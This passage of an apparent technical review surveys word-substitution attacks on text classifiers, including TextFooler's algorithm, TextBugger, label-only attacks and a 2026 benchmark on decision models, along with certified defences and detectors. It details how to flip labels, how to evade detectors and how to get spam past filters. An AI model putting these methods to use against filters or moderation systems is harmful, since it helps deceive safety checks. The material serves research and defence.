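4. It runs the classifier on the rest. If any candidate changes the label, the attack keeps the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

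Ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) warn in *TextBugger* that "worst" and "better" can be neighbours. In the first step, Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

In the third step of the published pseudocode, the encoder compares each new text with the version that already contains the earlier replacements. Several small shifts in meaning can therefore each pass the test and add up to a large one.

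### One review, word by word

One of Jin and colleagues' examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time. The three replacements below come from the paper, but the probabilities and the rejected candidate "conditions" are invented.

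| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Original review | 0.93 |
| Without "contrived" | 0.61 |
| Without "totally" | 0.74 |
| Without "situations" | 0.83 |
| "contrived" → "engineered" | 0.72 |
| Also "totally" → "fully" | 0.58 |
| Also "situations" → "conditions" | 0.43 |
| Or instead "situations" → "circumstances" | 0.47 |

"Contrived" has the highest importance, 0.93 − 0.61 = 0.32, so TextFooler starts there. Of the candidates that pass the filters, "engineered" lowers the probability of the negative label most, but the label doesn't change, so the attack continues. At the third word, two candidates push that probability below one half. "Conditions" lowers it further, but since either one changes the label, TextFooler chooses by similarity and takes "circumstances". The finished review says that the characters, "cast in impossibly engineered circumstances,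 are fully estranged from reality", and the LSTM labels it positive.

Most readers would surely still call this a bad review, but the first replacement weakens the criticism. "Contrived" is negative and "engineered" is close to neutral, so the classifier has lost a real clue, though not the only one. The attack changed three of the twelve words, or 25%, compared with an average of 14.9% for short film reviews against this LSTM. It used 126 queries on average.

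### BERT before and after the attack

The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for BERT. MultiNLI is an inference dataset like SNLI, but with text from more varied sources. On both datasets, the attack changes only the hypothesis.

| Data | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
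| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Pretraining helped a little against TextFooler. One of the older networks classified none of the long film reviews correctly after the attack had changed 3.5% of the words. But fooling BERT sometimes took large changes. On AG News, TextFooler changed 22% of the text, or more than nine words per article, which is far more than HotFlip typically changed. The fake news detector was the hardest to fool, mainly because the attack could easily make a real story look fake but seldom made a fake one look real.

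The attack depends heavily on how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues chose the same share of words to replace at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence filter lowered accuracy only a little further, to 6.2%, so the filter seldom blocked a replacement that the attack needed. It did catch some nonsense, such as "very diction" for faces that the review had called expressive.

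Jin and colleagues also asked native English speakers to judge 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI examples, with two judges for each task. The original and altered versions had the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. The judges also rated the two versions as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the SNLI examples. They rated the grammar of the altered reviews at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals.

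For reviews, these checks covered only the attack on the LSTM, so nobody checked the sentiment examples that misled BERT. The grammar scores are also less certain than the published paper suggests. In *TextFool*, an earlier draft of the same work, Jin, Jin and colleagues reported 3.31 for the altered reviews and 3.91 for the altered SNLI examples. The later paper reports 4.01 and 4.27 without explaining the improvement.

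### Other ways to find a replacement

Alzantot and colleagues published an earlier synonym attack in 2018 that, unlike TextFooler, searches with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most damaging ones, adds random replacements and repeats. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate on SNLI, 95.8% against 70.0%.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that TextFooler's higher success rate in this comparison came from looser rules about which words could be substituted. The genetic attack required a similarity of at least 0.75 between the old word and the new one. TextFooler, by their account, required only 0.5, although the TextFooler paper says 0.7. When they ran both searches on short film reviews under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded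 slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1%. TextFooler's search was much faster, however, needing 77 queries per review compared with about 3,200.

BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, rank words much as TextFooler does but get their replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. BAE can also insert extra words. The replacements fit the surrounding sentence, so the result often reads smoothly. But the model isn't trained to favor synonyms of the missing word, so it can fill the blank in "The film was ___" with "dull" as readily as "brilliant".

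TextBugger combines synonyms with misspellings. In a long text, it first looks for the sentences that matter to the classification. For an important word such as "foolish", it tries inserting a space ("f oolish"), dropping a letter ("folish"), swapping two letters ("fooilsh"), using a look-alike character ("fo0lish") and substituting a neighbour ("silly"). It keeps whichever change lowers the classifier's confidence most. Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 100% on IMDB reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifiers. People still understood 94.9% of the altered texts, perhaps because four of the five changes leave the original word recognisable.

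### Attacks that see only the final label

Many public services return a label without probabilities. An attacker then usually learns nothing from deleting a word, because the label stays the same. Label-only attacks instead replace words with random synonyms until the label changes, restore as many of the original words as they can while the label stays wrong, and then try to improve the remaining replacements. HLA (2021) does this with a genetic algorithm. TextHoaxer (2022) and LeapAttack (2023) estimate something like a gradient from the labels alone, and HQA-Attack (2024) searches for a promising direction one position at a time.

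Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, published in July, argue that these methods settle one position and move on, and so miss good combinations of words. LBA can return to any position it has changed. In each round it picks one of them at random, tries another synonym, and decides whether the new text $x'$ is worth a query by comparing it with the current text $x^*$:

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\, g(x' \mid x^*)}\right)$$

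The score $\pi$ is the product of two parts. The first is higher if changes at that position have often appeared in earlier successful attacks. The second rates the text for similarity to the original, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency. The function $g$ gives the chance of moving from one text to the other and depends on how similar each is to the original. LBA can compute $\alpha$ without running the target model, and it is more likely to query the model when $\alpha$ is higher.

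With 50 queries per short film review, the label-only attacks all changed BERT's label at the same rate, 90.7%, because they share the same random start. LBA changed the fewest words, 14.0%, compared with 21.6% for the next-best label-only attack. TextFooler succeeded only 13.7% of the time, even though it had access to probabilities. It uses about 20 of the 50 queries on deletions before it replaces any words. Against a small version of GPT-4o, LBA changed the label of 71.7% of the reviews, but it had to change about a fifth of the words.

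Ten volunteers then labelled 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two collections. They agreed with the original label on 90.6% of the long film reviews but on only 70.4% of the short ones, where guessing would give 50%. This was still the best result of the five label-only attacks. Guo and colleagues give no figure for the volunteers on unaltered reviews, where some disagreement is normal, so the share of invalid examples is probably somewhat below 30%, which is still too large to ignore. Agreement may be higher on long reviews because they repeat their opinion in sentences that the attack doesn't change.

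### Judges who were "not sure"

Morris and colleagues thought that asking people about similarity was unreliable, because two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if the one changed word reverses the meaning. They instead showed ten crowdworkers each pair of texts and asked how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

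Ten attacks that they picked at random show why. TextFooler turned a "powerful" story into a "pompous" one, and "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals". Both times BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is hard to call an error. In another review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", whose meaning is unclear. But in another of the ten, a "passable date film" became a "presentable" one, and BERT's switch from negative to positive looks like a mistake.

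In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors than in the original text, including some that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". Crowdworkers asked whether a short review was real or altered by a computer answered correctly 69.2% of the time.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter rules. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, using a different sentence encoder, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error.

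| Data | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not measured | not measured |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not measured | not measured |

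Success fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. The lost successes were not necessarily all invalid, because a filter strict enough to raise the average score to about 4 also rejects good replacements. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it raised success on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Morris and colleagues had set this limit by asking people whether swapping two words preserves a sentence's meaning "in general", without showing them a sentence. That is hard to judge for pairs like "situations" and "circumstances", which are interchangeable in only some sentences. The true rate of valid successes probably lies between the strict figures and the original ones, but the table can't show where.

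In some of the surviving examples, the substitution clearly preserves the meaning. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "films" replaced "film".

Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that the similarity filter is also a model that makes mistakes, so an attack that tries many replacements may succeed because of the filter's mistakes as well as the classifier's. In his example, someone changes the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder accepts the two as equivalent, and the classifier rightly changes its answer, but the usual scoring would count that as the classifier's error. When Morris deliberately attacked the filters by swapping in antonyms, he succeeded less than half as often as when he attacked the classifiers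 at the same settings. He concluded that most reported successes may well be caused by classifier errors.

The doubts about meaning also affect adversarial training. After Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's examples, its accuracy under a new attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated this with five random starting points and found no significant gain. Their results varied so much between starting points that they suspect the earlier gain was luck. Training on TextFooler's examples even lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on the much smaller set from the strict attack raised it slightly. This makes sense if many of TextFooler's examples are invalid, because a review is mislabelled if the word changes alter its opinion but the old label is kept.

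### Counting a success only if the label still holds

Gupta and colleagues proposed building such checks into the success rate itself. Let $C$ be the set of texts that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, $x'$ the altered version of a text $x$, and $y$ its original label. Their corrected rate is:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}[f(x') \neq y] \;\cdot\; \mathbb{1}[d(x') = \text{real}] \;\cdot\; \mathbb{1}[h(x') = y]$$

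The first factor is the ordinary success rate. The second requires that a detector $d$, a separate model trained to spot altered texts, classifies the text as genuine. The third requires that $h(x')$, the right label for the altered text, is still $y$. A detector that rejected everything would reduce the rate to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often theirs rejected genuine texts, which was 6.6% on MultiNLI and 0.8% on AG News.

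The researchers ran five attacks on 19 models and scored 100 examples from each dataset. The largest drop was in TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MultiNLI, which fell from 94.9% to 6%.

The two added conditions measure different things. Three of the five attacks changed the true label in about 40% of cases, averaged over the models, and BAE changed it in even more. If 40% also held for TextFooler's attack on GPT-2 XL, the label condition alone would lower the 94.9% to about 57%. The other 51 points would then come from the detector. That part of the drop is much less impressive, because Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector on TextFooler's own examples. It was therefore tested on a pattern it had been trained to find, like the BiDAF model trained on AddSent's distractors.

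On MultiNLI, the detector also caught between 40% and 84% of the valid examples from attacks it had not trained on, except for BAE's, most of which it missed. But none of the attacks was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector could treat "altered" as one more output to avoid and search for words that fool both models. The rough 57% is therefore a better guide to how well GPT-2 XL reads than the 6%.

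The 40% figure is also uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues took the new labels from GPT-4, which they estimate is wrong 10–20% of the time. These errors mostly inflate the count. If GPT-4 mislabels 15% of all texts, it reports a false change for about 15% of the texts whose label stayed the same, and a measured 40% corresponds to a true rate of about a third. One of the researchers also checked a sample by hand and found that 35% of TextFooler's MultiNLI examples had no clear label, compared with 17% for DeepWordBug, which edits characters.

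The problem was smaller on AG News, where only 12% of TextFooler's examples had no clear label. A story about a football match is still a sports story after many clumsy replacements, whereas changing a single word can affect whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues had found a smaller difference of the same kind between film reviews and SNLI with their own judges.

### Which attacks keep the label

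*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared nine word-replacement attacks. With 378 participants, it is the largest of these human studies. All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words, and every altered text had misled a sentiment classifier. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The table shows five of the attacks. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, the database that AddSent used to find antonyms.

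| Attack | Source of new words | Given the original label | Suspected of being altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym-tuned vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | Synonym-tuned vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Unaltered text | None | 88.8% | 21.4% |

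Where the new words come from seems to matter most. TextFooler's examples were not significantly harder for people to label than unaltered reviews, but people did little better than guessing on BAE's. This would make sense if a model that fills in blanks often proposes a word with the opposite meaning.

TextFooler's good result doesn't necessarily contradict the verdict of Morris and colleagues' judges, who had answered a different question. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked whether the original meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 to 4, and TextFooler averaged only 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost". A review can lose much of what it says about the actors and the plot and still be plainly positive. A valid example against a sentiment classifier only has to keep the sentiment, so most of TextFooler's successes on reviews are probably valid. The same damage to a MultiNLI sentence would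 often change the correct answer.

The figures for suspicion may be too high for a typical attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly from lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, and people were more suspicious of the heavily altered ones. The amount of change had no measurable effect on whether people chose the original label.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, also rated TextFooler the best overall of six attacks, but they were harsher about sentiment. All three attacks that they showed to people tended to lose the original sentiment, especially in short restaurant reviews, and they wrote that such methods in a way "cheat". They also found that TextFooler's examples transferred worst to BERT. The attack stops as soon as the target's label changes, so the target only barely misclassifies its texts, and another model may well label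 them correctly. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' figures, in which BERT still correctly labelled 90.2% of the long film reviews that had misled one of the older networks.

### Building a benchmark from what is left

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) needed valid adversarial examples for their public benchmark, *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks and asked annotators to label the results. At least four of the five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. Wang and colleagues describe the other 90% or so as invalid or ambiguous.

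That is far worse than anything in the other studies, but the numbers aren't directly comparable. Agreement by four people out of five is a strict standard, and some of the tasks are difficult even with unaltered text. The selection may also have favoured invalid examples. Wang and colleagues kept an example only if it misled all three of the models they used for the attacks. An edit that changes the right answer should make every good model change its label, so invalid examples pass this test easily.

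The examples that passed every check are still difficult for models. ELECTRA-large, a pretrained model that Wang and colleagues had not used to build the attacks, scored 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on the adversarial ones. Only about half of the benchmark comes from attacks on words, and the rest includes paraphrases, added distractions and examples written by people, so the drop doesn't measure synonym attacks alone. It is still good evidence that many real failures remain after careful checking, and that some of them transfer to models that weren't used to build the attacks. The review process for JevAdvBench, a 2026 benchmark for models that return decisions, also covers whether the right answer is still right after the attack.

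### What an attacker needs from the text

An attacker with a practical aim may not care about all of these rules. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegal copies of a document. The recipients know that somebody has altered the text to get it past a filter, and don't mind as long as they can follow it. A spammer can also tolerate clumsy wording if the offer is still clear. But odd vocabulary in a phishing message may warn the victim. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the system and the attacker before choosing their criteria.

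Some attackers don't need a natural style, but nearly all need to preserve the point of the message, which is the third factor in Gupta and colleagues' formula. For example, an attack fails if it gets an insult past a filter by turning it into a compliment.

Even the low success rates under strict rules give an attacker a reasonable chance. The strict version of TextFooler succeeded on 10.6% of short film reviews, with an average of 27 queries per review. If a spammer wrote ten drafts of a message and each independently had a 10.6% chance of getting through, at least one would do so 67% of the time. The other 89.4% of reviews may also be vulnerable, because the search tries only a small part of the possible combinations of word replacements. Ruling out every combination requires a proof, which Jia and colleagues set out to provide in 2019.

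## Jia et al. 2019: guaranteeing an answer under word substitutions

If each word of a 200-word review has two substitutes, the review has 3^200 versions, or about 10^95. An attack such as TextFooler tests at most a few thousand of them. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, looked for a calculation that covers all the versions at once. If the calculation proves that the classifier labels every version correctly, the review has a certificate.

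### What a failed attack leaves open

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much an attack can miss. They let the attacker change up to three letters in a film review, each to a neighbouring key, and used reviews short enough that they could test every possible version, at most 1.4 million per review. A classifier trained on HotFlip's examples got 74.9% of the reviews right under HotFlip, but only 25.8% when they tested every version. In one review whose label HotFlip had failed to change, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" switched the label from negative to positive.

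The gap was much smaller for synonyms (76.8% and 74.6%), where a review had at most about 5,000 versions. A failed attack is therefore the weakest evidence of robustness when a review has many versions, and the median review in Jia and colleagues' film data has 10^31 versions.

### Four words and 81 versions

The idea behind a certificate is easiest to see with a linear scorer, which gives each word a fixed score and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. Take the review "brilliant cast, slow start", with invented scores:

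| Word | Score | Substitutes | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 2.0 | superb 1.8, bright 1.1 | 1.1 |
| cast | 0.2 | actors 0.1, players 0.0 | 0.0 |
| slow | −0.6 | gradual −0.2, sluggish −0.9 | −0.9 |
| start | 0.1 | opening 0.2, beginning 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **1.7** | | **0.2** |

Each of the four words has three options, so there are 3^4 = 81 versions. No word can contribute less than its lowest score, so no version can score below 0.2, and all 81 are positive. Proving this requires only twelve scores, three per word. The 200-word review would require 600.

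Now suppose the review begins with "good" (1.2), whose substitutes are "fine" (0.7) and "decent" (0.5). The original total is 0.9, still positive, but the lowest total is −0.4, so the review gets no certificate. Here the lowest total belongs to a real version, "decent players, sluggish beginning", which the scorer labels negative. In symbols, with $s(w)$ for the score of a word and $S(x,i)$ for the words allowed at position $i$:

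$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \sum_i s(\tilde{x}_i) = \sum_i \min_{w \in S(x,i)} s(w)$$

### Pushing intervals through a network

In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so adding up each word's worst score no longer works. Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain that number for all versions of the text:

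1. For each position, take the vectors of the word and its substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These intervals form a box around the vectors.
2. For a weighted sum, combine the ends that make the result as low or as high as possible. If one input lies between 1 and 2 and has weight 2, and another lies between 0 and 3 and has weight −1, the sum lies between 2 − 3 = −1 and 4 − 0 = 4.
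3. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero. Doing this to both ends turns the interval into 0 to 4.
4. Continue to the output. With two labels, the output is a single number whose sign decides the label, and the text gets a certificate if the whole interval is on the correct side of zero.

Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and for attention weights, so that the method also worked on LSTMs and simple attention models.

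The intervals are often wider than necessary. Suppose a word and its only substitute have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0). A unit that adds the two coordinates outputs 1 for either word. But the box lets each coordinate vary separately between 0 and 1, so the interval for the sum runs from 0 to 2. Later layers start from these widened intervals and can widen them further.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an extreme example for models that read one word at a time, in which the true effect of a change shrinks by about 15% at each step but the intervals grow by about 20%. After 50 steps, the true values are less than five times the size of the input change, while the intervals extend to more than 20,000 times that size.

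Loose intervals can't produce a false certificate, but they can leave a text uncertified even when no attack could change the model's answer. So for a neural network, unlike the linear scorer, a missing certificate doesn't prove that a harmful version of the text exists.

Jia and colleagues dealt with the looseness by training the network to keep its intervals narrow. If $f$ is the ordinary loss and $u$ is the upper end of the interval for the loss, training minimises

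$$(1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the worst case counts. Training starts with small boxes and gradually expands them to full size. The network also learns to transform the word vectors so that a word and its substitutes fit into a tighter box. Without this step, the researchers couldn't get certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development reviews.

### Results on film reviews and SNLI

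Each word had up to eight substitutes, taken from its nearest neighbours in word vectors tuned for synonyms, like those TextFooler uses. A language model then removed substitutes that made the passage much less likely. The lists depend only on the original text, so an attacker can't gradually change a word's meaning through a series of replacements.

Giving all synonyms the same vector would be a simpler defence, but it would also merge words with very different meanings, because chains of neighbours connect them. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of their 50,000 words would end up in a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

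The table compares three kinds of training. Data augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each training text. The attack was a genetic search like the one TextFooler was compared with. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the intervals prove that every version gets the right label.

| Data and model | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
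| IMDB, convolutional network | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag-of-words network | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag-of-words network | Data augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag-of-words network | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

A network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For the IMDB network trained with interval bounds, that range is 74.2% to 75.0%, so even a perfect attack would lower accuracy by less than one more point. For the network trained with augmentation, the range is 0.3% to 35.2%. The low certified figures for the other two kinds of training are partly due to loose intervals, so accuracy under attack is the fairer comparison. By that measure, augmentation did almost as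 well as interval-bound training on SNLI, probably because SNLI's hypotheses are short and have far fewer versions.

The guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The IMDB network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it larger didn't help. If all errors are equally bad, these figures imply that the certified network makes fewer errors overall only when attackers have altered more than about 11% of the reviews. Attackers might alter that share of the messages reaching a spam filter, but they seem unlikely to alter that many reviews on a film site.

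Training took two to four times as long as usual, but computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds. Attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

### Voting over randomly altered copies

Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they are too loose to use on BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided this problem by using only the classifier's outputs. Their method, a form of randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a text and replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. The classifier labels every copy, and the method returns the most common label.

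An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes the set from which the copies draw. But synonyms have many related words in common, so most of the possible copies stay the same. If $q_i$ is the share of the set that survives the $i$-th swap, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

$$1 - \prod_i q_i$$

Suppose the classifier labels 80% of the copies positive and 20% negative, and each swap preserves 95% of the set. Four swaps can change at most 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%, of the labels, so at least 61.5% are still positive and the result stays the same. Eight swaps could change 33.7%, enough to reverse the result.

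The certificate in Ye and colleagues' experiments holds even if an attacker replaces every word with a synonym from the researchers' list. Words connected by synonyms share one set of replacements if their group has fewer than 100 words, so swaps within the group don't affect the vote. The certificate applies to the vote, which may differ from the classifier's answer to the original text. It is also statistical, because the researchers estimated the vote from 5,000 copies and accepted a 1% chance of error for each text.

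With BERT, they certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Ordinary BERT got 91% right without an attack and 20.1% under TextFooler. With a convolutional network, the vote certified 81.16%, compared with the 79.74% they obtained using Jia and colleagues' method on the same synonym lists. The gain was larger on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where the certified share rose from 14.00% to 24.92%.

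The main drawback is that each certificate requires running the classifier 5,000 times. Larger sets can also reduce accuracy. With sets of up to 20 words, the convolutional network got 88.47% of unaltered reviews right but certified only 65.58%. With sets of up to 1,000, it certified 65.13%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews was only 67.54% because the random replacements had destroyed much of the meaning. In the 2022 comparison, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its settings became more protective.

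### The same idea for large language models

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied voting to GPT-3.5, which they could use only through its public interface. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 copies, replaces some of the words in each with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote among GPT-3.5's answers for the rest.

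The resulting certificate gives how many words an attacker can replace without changing the answer. This number averaged 1.58 for short film reviews, 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. Unlike the certificates of Jia and Ye, it doesn't restrict the replacements to a list, but it covers only a few replacements.

It is also a much weaker guarantee, because the number applies to the shortened text. Changing one word of the full text might lead the language model to keep different words, which would change the shortened text in several places.

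The calculation also depends on an approximation. Suppose each copy keeps a fifth of the words and there are two labels. A copy then has a 20% chance of keeping the word the attacker changed, so one change could shift up to 20% of the votes, and a label with 65% could fall to 45% and lose. Wang and colleagues multiply the 20% by the label's share of the vote, which reduces the possible shift to 13 points. The label then keeps 52%, and the prediction is certified. To justify this step, they assume without proof that two events are approximately independent. Even the 20% holds only if the filled-in words depend only on the words kept, whereas a synonym depends on the word it replaces.

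The method helped somewhat as an ordinary defence. When Wang and colleagues used it to defend Vicuna, an open language model, the TextBugger attack, which edits letters as well as words, succeeded on 29.8% of AG News articles and 41.3% of short film reviews. Against the best earlier voting method, it succeeded on 34.4% and 44.6%.

### Correcting or flagging altered text

Defences without certificates usually need less computation and can leave the classifier unchanged. Under a one-letter attack, BERT scored 75.0% with the spelling corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, but 47.0% after adversarial training. When the attacker made two edits, the corrector raised accuracy from 24.6% to 68.0%. The corrector works well partly because it replaces any word it can't recognise with "a", which gives the attacker little to exploit.

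The corrector lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews by two points. It lowered accuracy by five points on a task where BERT judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, because it also changed correctly spelled names. The one-letter figure is close to a guarantee for the tested reviews because that attack tries every allowed edit, but the two-letter attack doesn't try them all.

A spelling corrector is little help against TextFooler, whose replacements are mostly spelled correctly. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to detect texts altered this way. Their detector uses a part of ELECTRA that was pretrained to spot words replaced by another model. It hides the five words that this part rates most suspicious, then runs the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes by more than about 0.3, the detector flags the text.

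In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label switched from Science/Technology to World, with a confidence of 0.54. When the suspicious words were hidden, the classifier returned to Science/Technology with a confidence of 0.96.

The detector caught 96.3% to 100% of altered texts across four word-replacement attacks and three datasets, at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts. It needs only two runs of the classifier. But if one message in a thousand is an attack, this setting produces about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches. Like Gupta and colleagues' detector, it wasn't tested against attacks designed to evade it. An attacker could evade it by altering so many words that hiding five doesn't restore the label.

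### Changes outside the list

A better search for adversarial examples cannot break a certificate, but the certificate covers only the substitutions on its list. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, almost half of the vocabulary had no listed substitutes, so the certificate holds only if the attacker leaves those words unchanged. Swapping in a synonym missing from the list could still change the predicted label of a certified review.

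The list also allowed substitutions that can change a review's meaning, such as "toughest" for "worst" and "wicked" for "bad". A classifier certified on such a review must give the same answer with either word, so certification can require overstability. Later work such as *S-GBT* (2026) still builds its lists from nearest neighbours.

Certificates against changed letters exist but are weak so far. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certified 38.80% of AG News articles against one inserted, deleted or replaced character and 13.93% against two. HotFlip typically changed about eight characters in a text of 200. Jia and colleagues' certificate doesn't cover flipped letters or added sentences, so an attacker could leave every listed word unchanged and put a trigger in front of the review. Even a review with separate certificates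 for synonyms and letters has no guarantee against an attack like TextBugger, which uses both kinds of change in the same text.

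## JevAdvBench 2026: attacks on models that return decisions

Since September 2026, software developers have been able to use typed decision models as an alternative to text classifiers. These are language models that return a probability, an option or a level instead of text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, tested how easily an attacker can make such models decide wrongly. Their attacks changed 46.3% of the correct decisions made by Jev, the best-known typed decision model, whereas repeating the same requests unaltered gave wrong answers only 0.17% of the time. Bad arguments for a wrong answer did much more damage than flipped letters and synonyms, though it is debatable whether the two kinds of attack test the same thing.

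### A classifier that takes its labels from the request

A request to a typed decision model contains a text, called the state, and a question with a fixed set of answers. The model might return the probability that a customer wants a refund, choose the department that should handle the message, or rate its urgency from 0 to 3. The program that sent the request can use the answer directly.

A classifier trained on AG News can only choose among that dataset's four topics. With a typed decision model, the caller names the options in each request, so the same model can sort news and then check for spam, as Tang and Zheng (2026) explain in *Typed Decision Models*. TypeSafe released Jev, a model of this kind, on 15 September 2026. The company charges about four cents per million input tokens and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Jev's design is secret, but many open models offer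 the same kind of interface, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) mentions a public leaderboard with about 150 of them.

Web services often carry out a model's decisions automatically when its confidence is above a threshold, and send the rest to a person. An attacker can try to get a wrong decision through this confidence gate, or lower the model's confidence in correct decisions until the staff have too many cases to review. The model also returns probabilities with its answers, which attacks like TextFooler need.

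### Which changed decisions count

The benchmark has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as customer support and content moderation. A changed decision isn't necessarily an error caused by the attack, so Hu and colleagues took several precautions.

JevAdvBench attacked only decisions that were initially correct. Jev had to answer the unaltered question correctly twice before the search and at least two times out of three after it. Language models then reviewed the altered questions and removed those whose correct answer seemed to have changed, leaving 5,586 of 7,802.

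Jev sometimes answers the same request differently, so a search that tries hundreds of versions of a question will occasionally get a wrong answer by chance. JevAdvBench therefore sent each altered question to Jev three more times after the search, and counted the attack as successful only if at least two of those answers were wrong. This excludes most of the accidental errors from the results. The unaltered questions produced 4 wrong answers in 2,388 calls, a noise floor of 0.17%.

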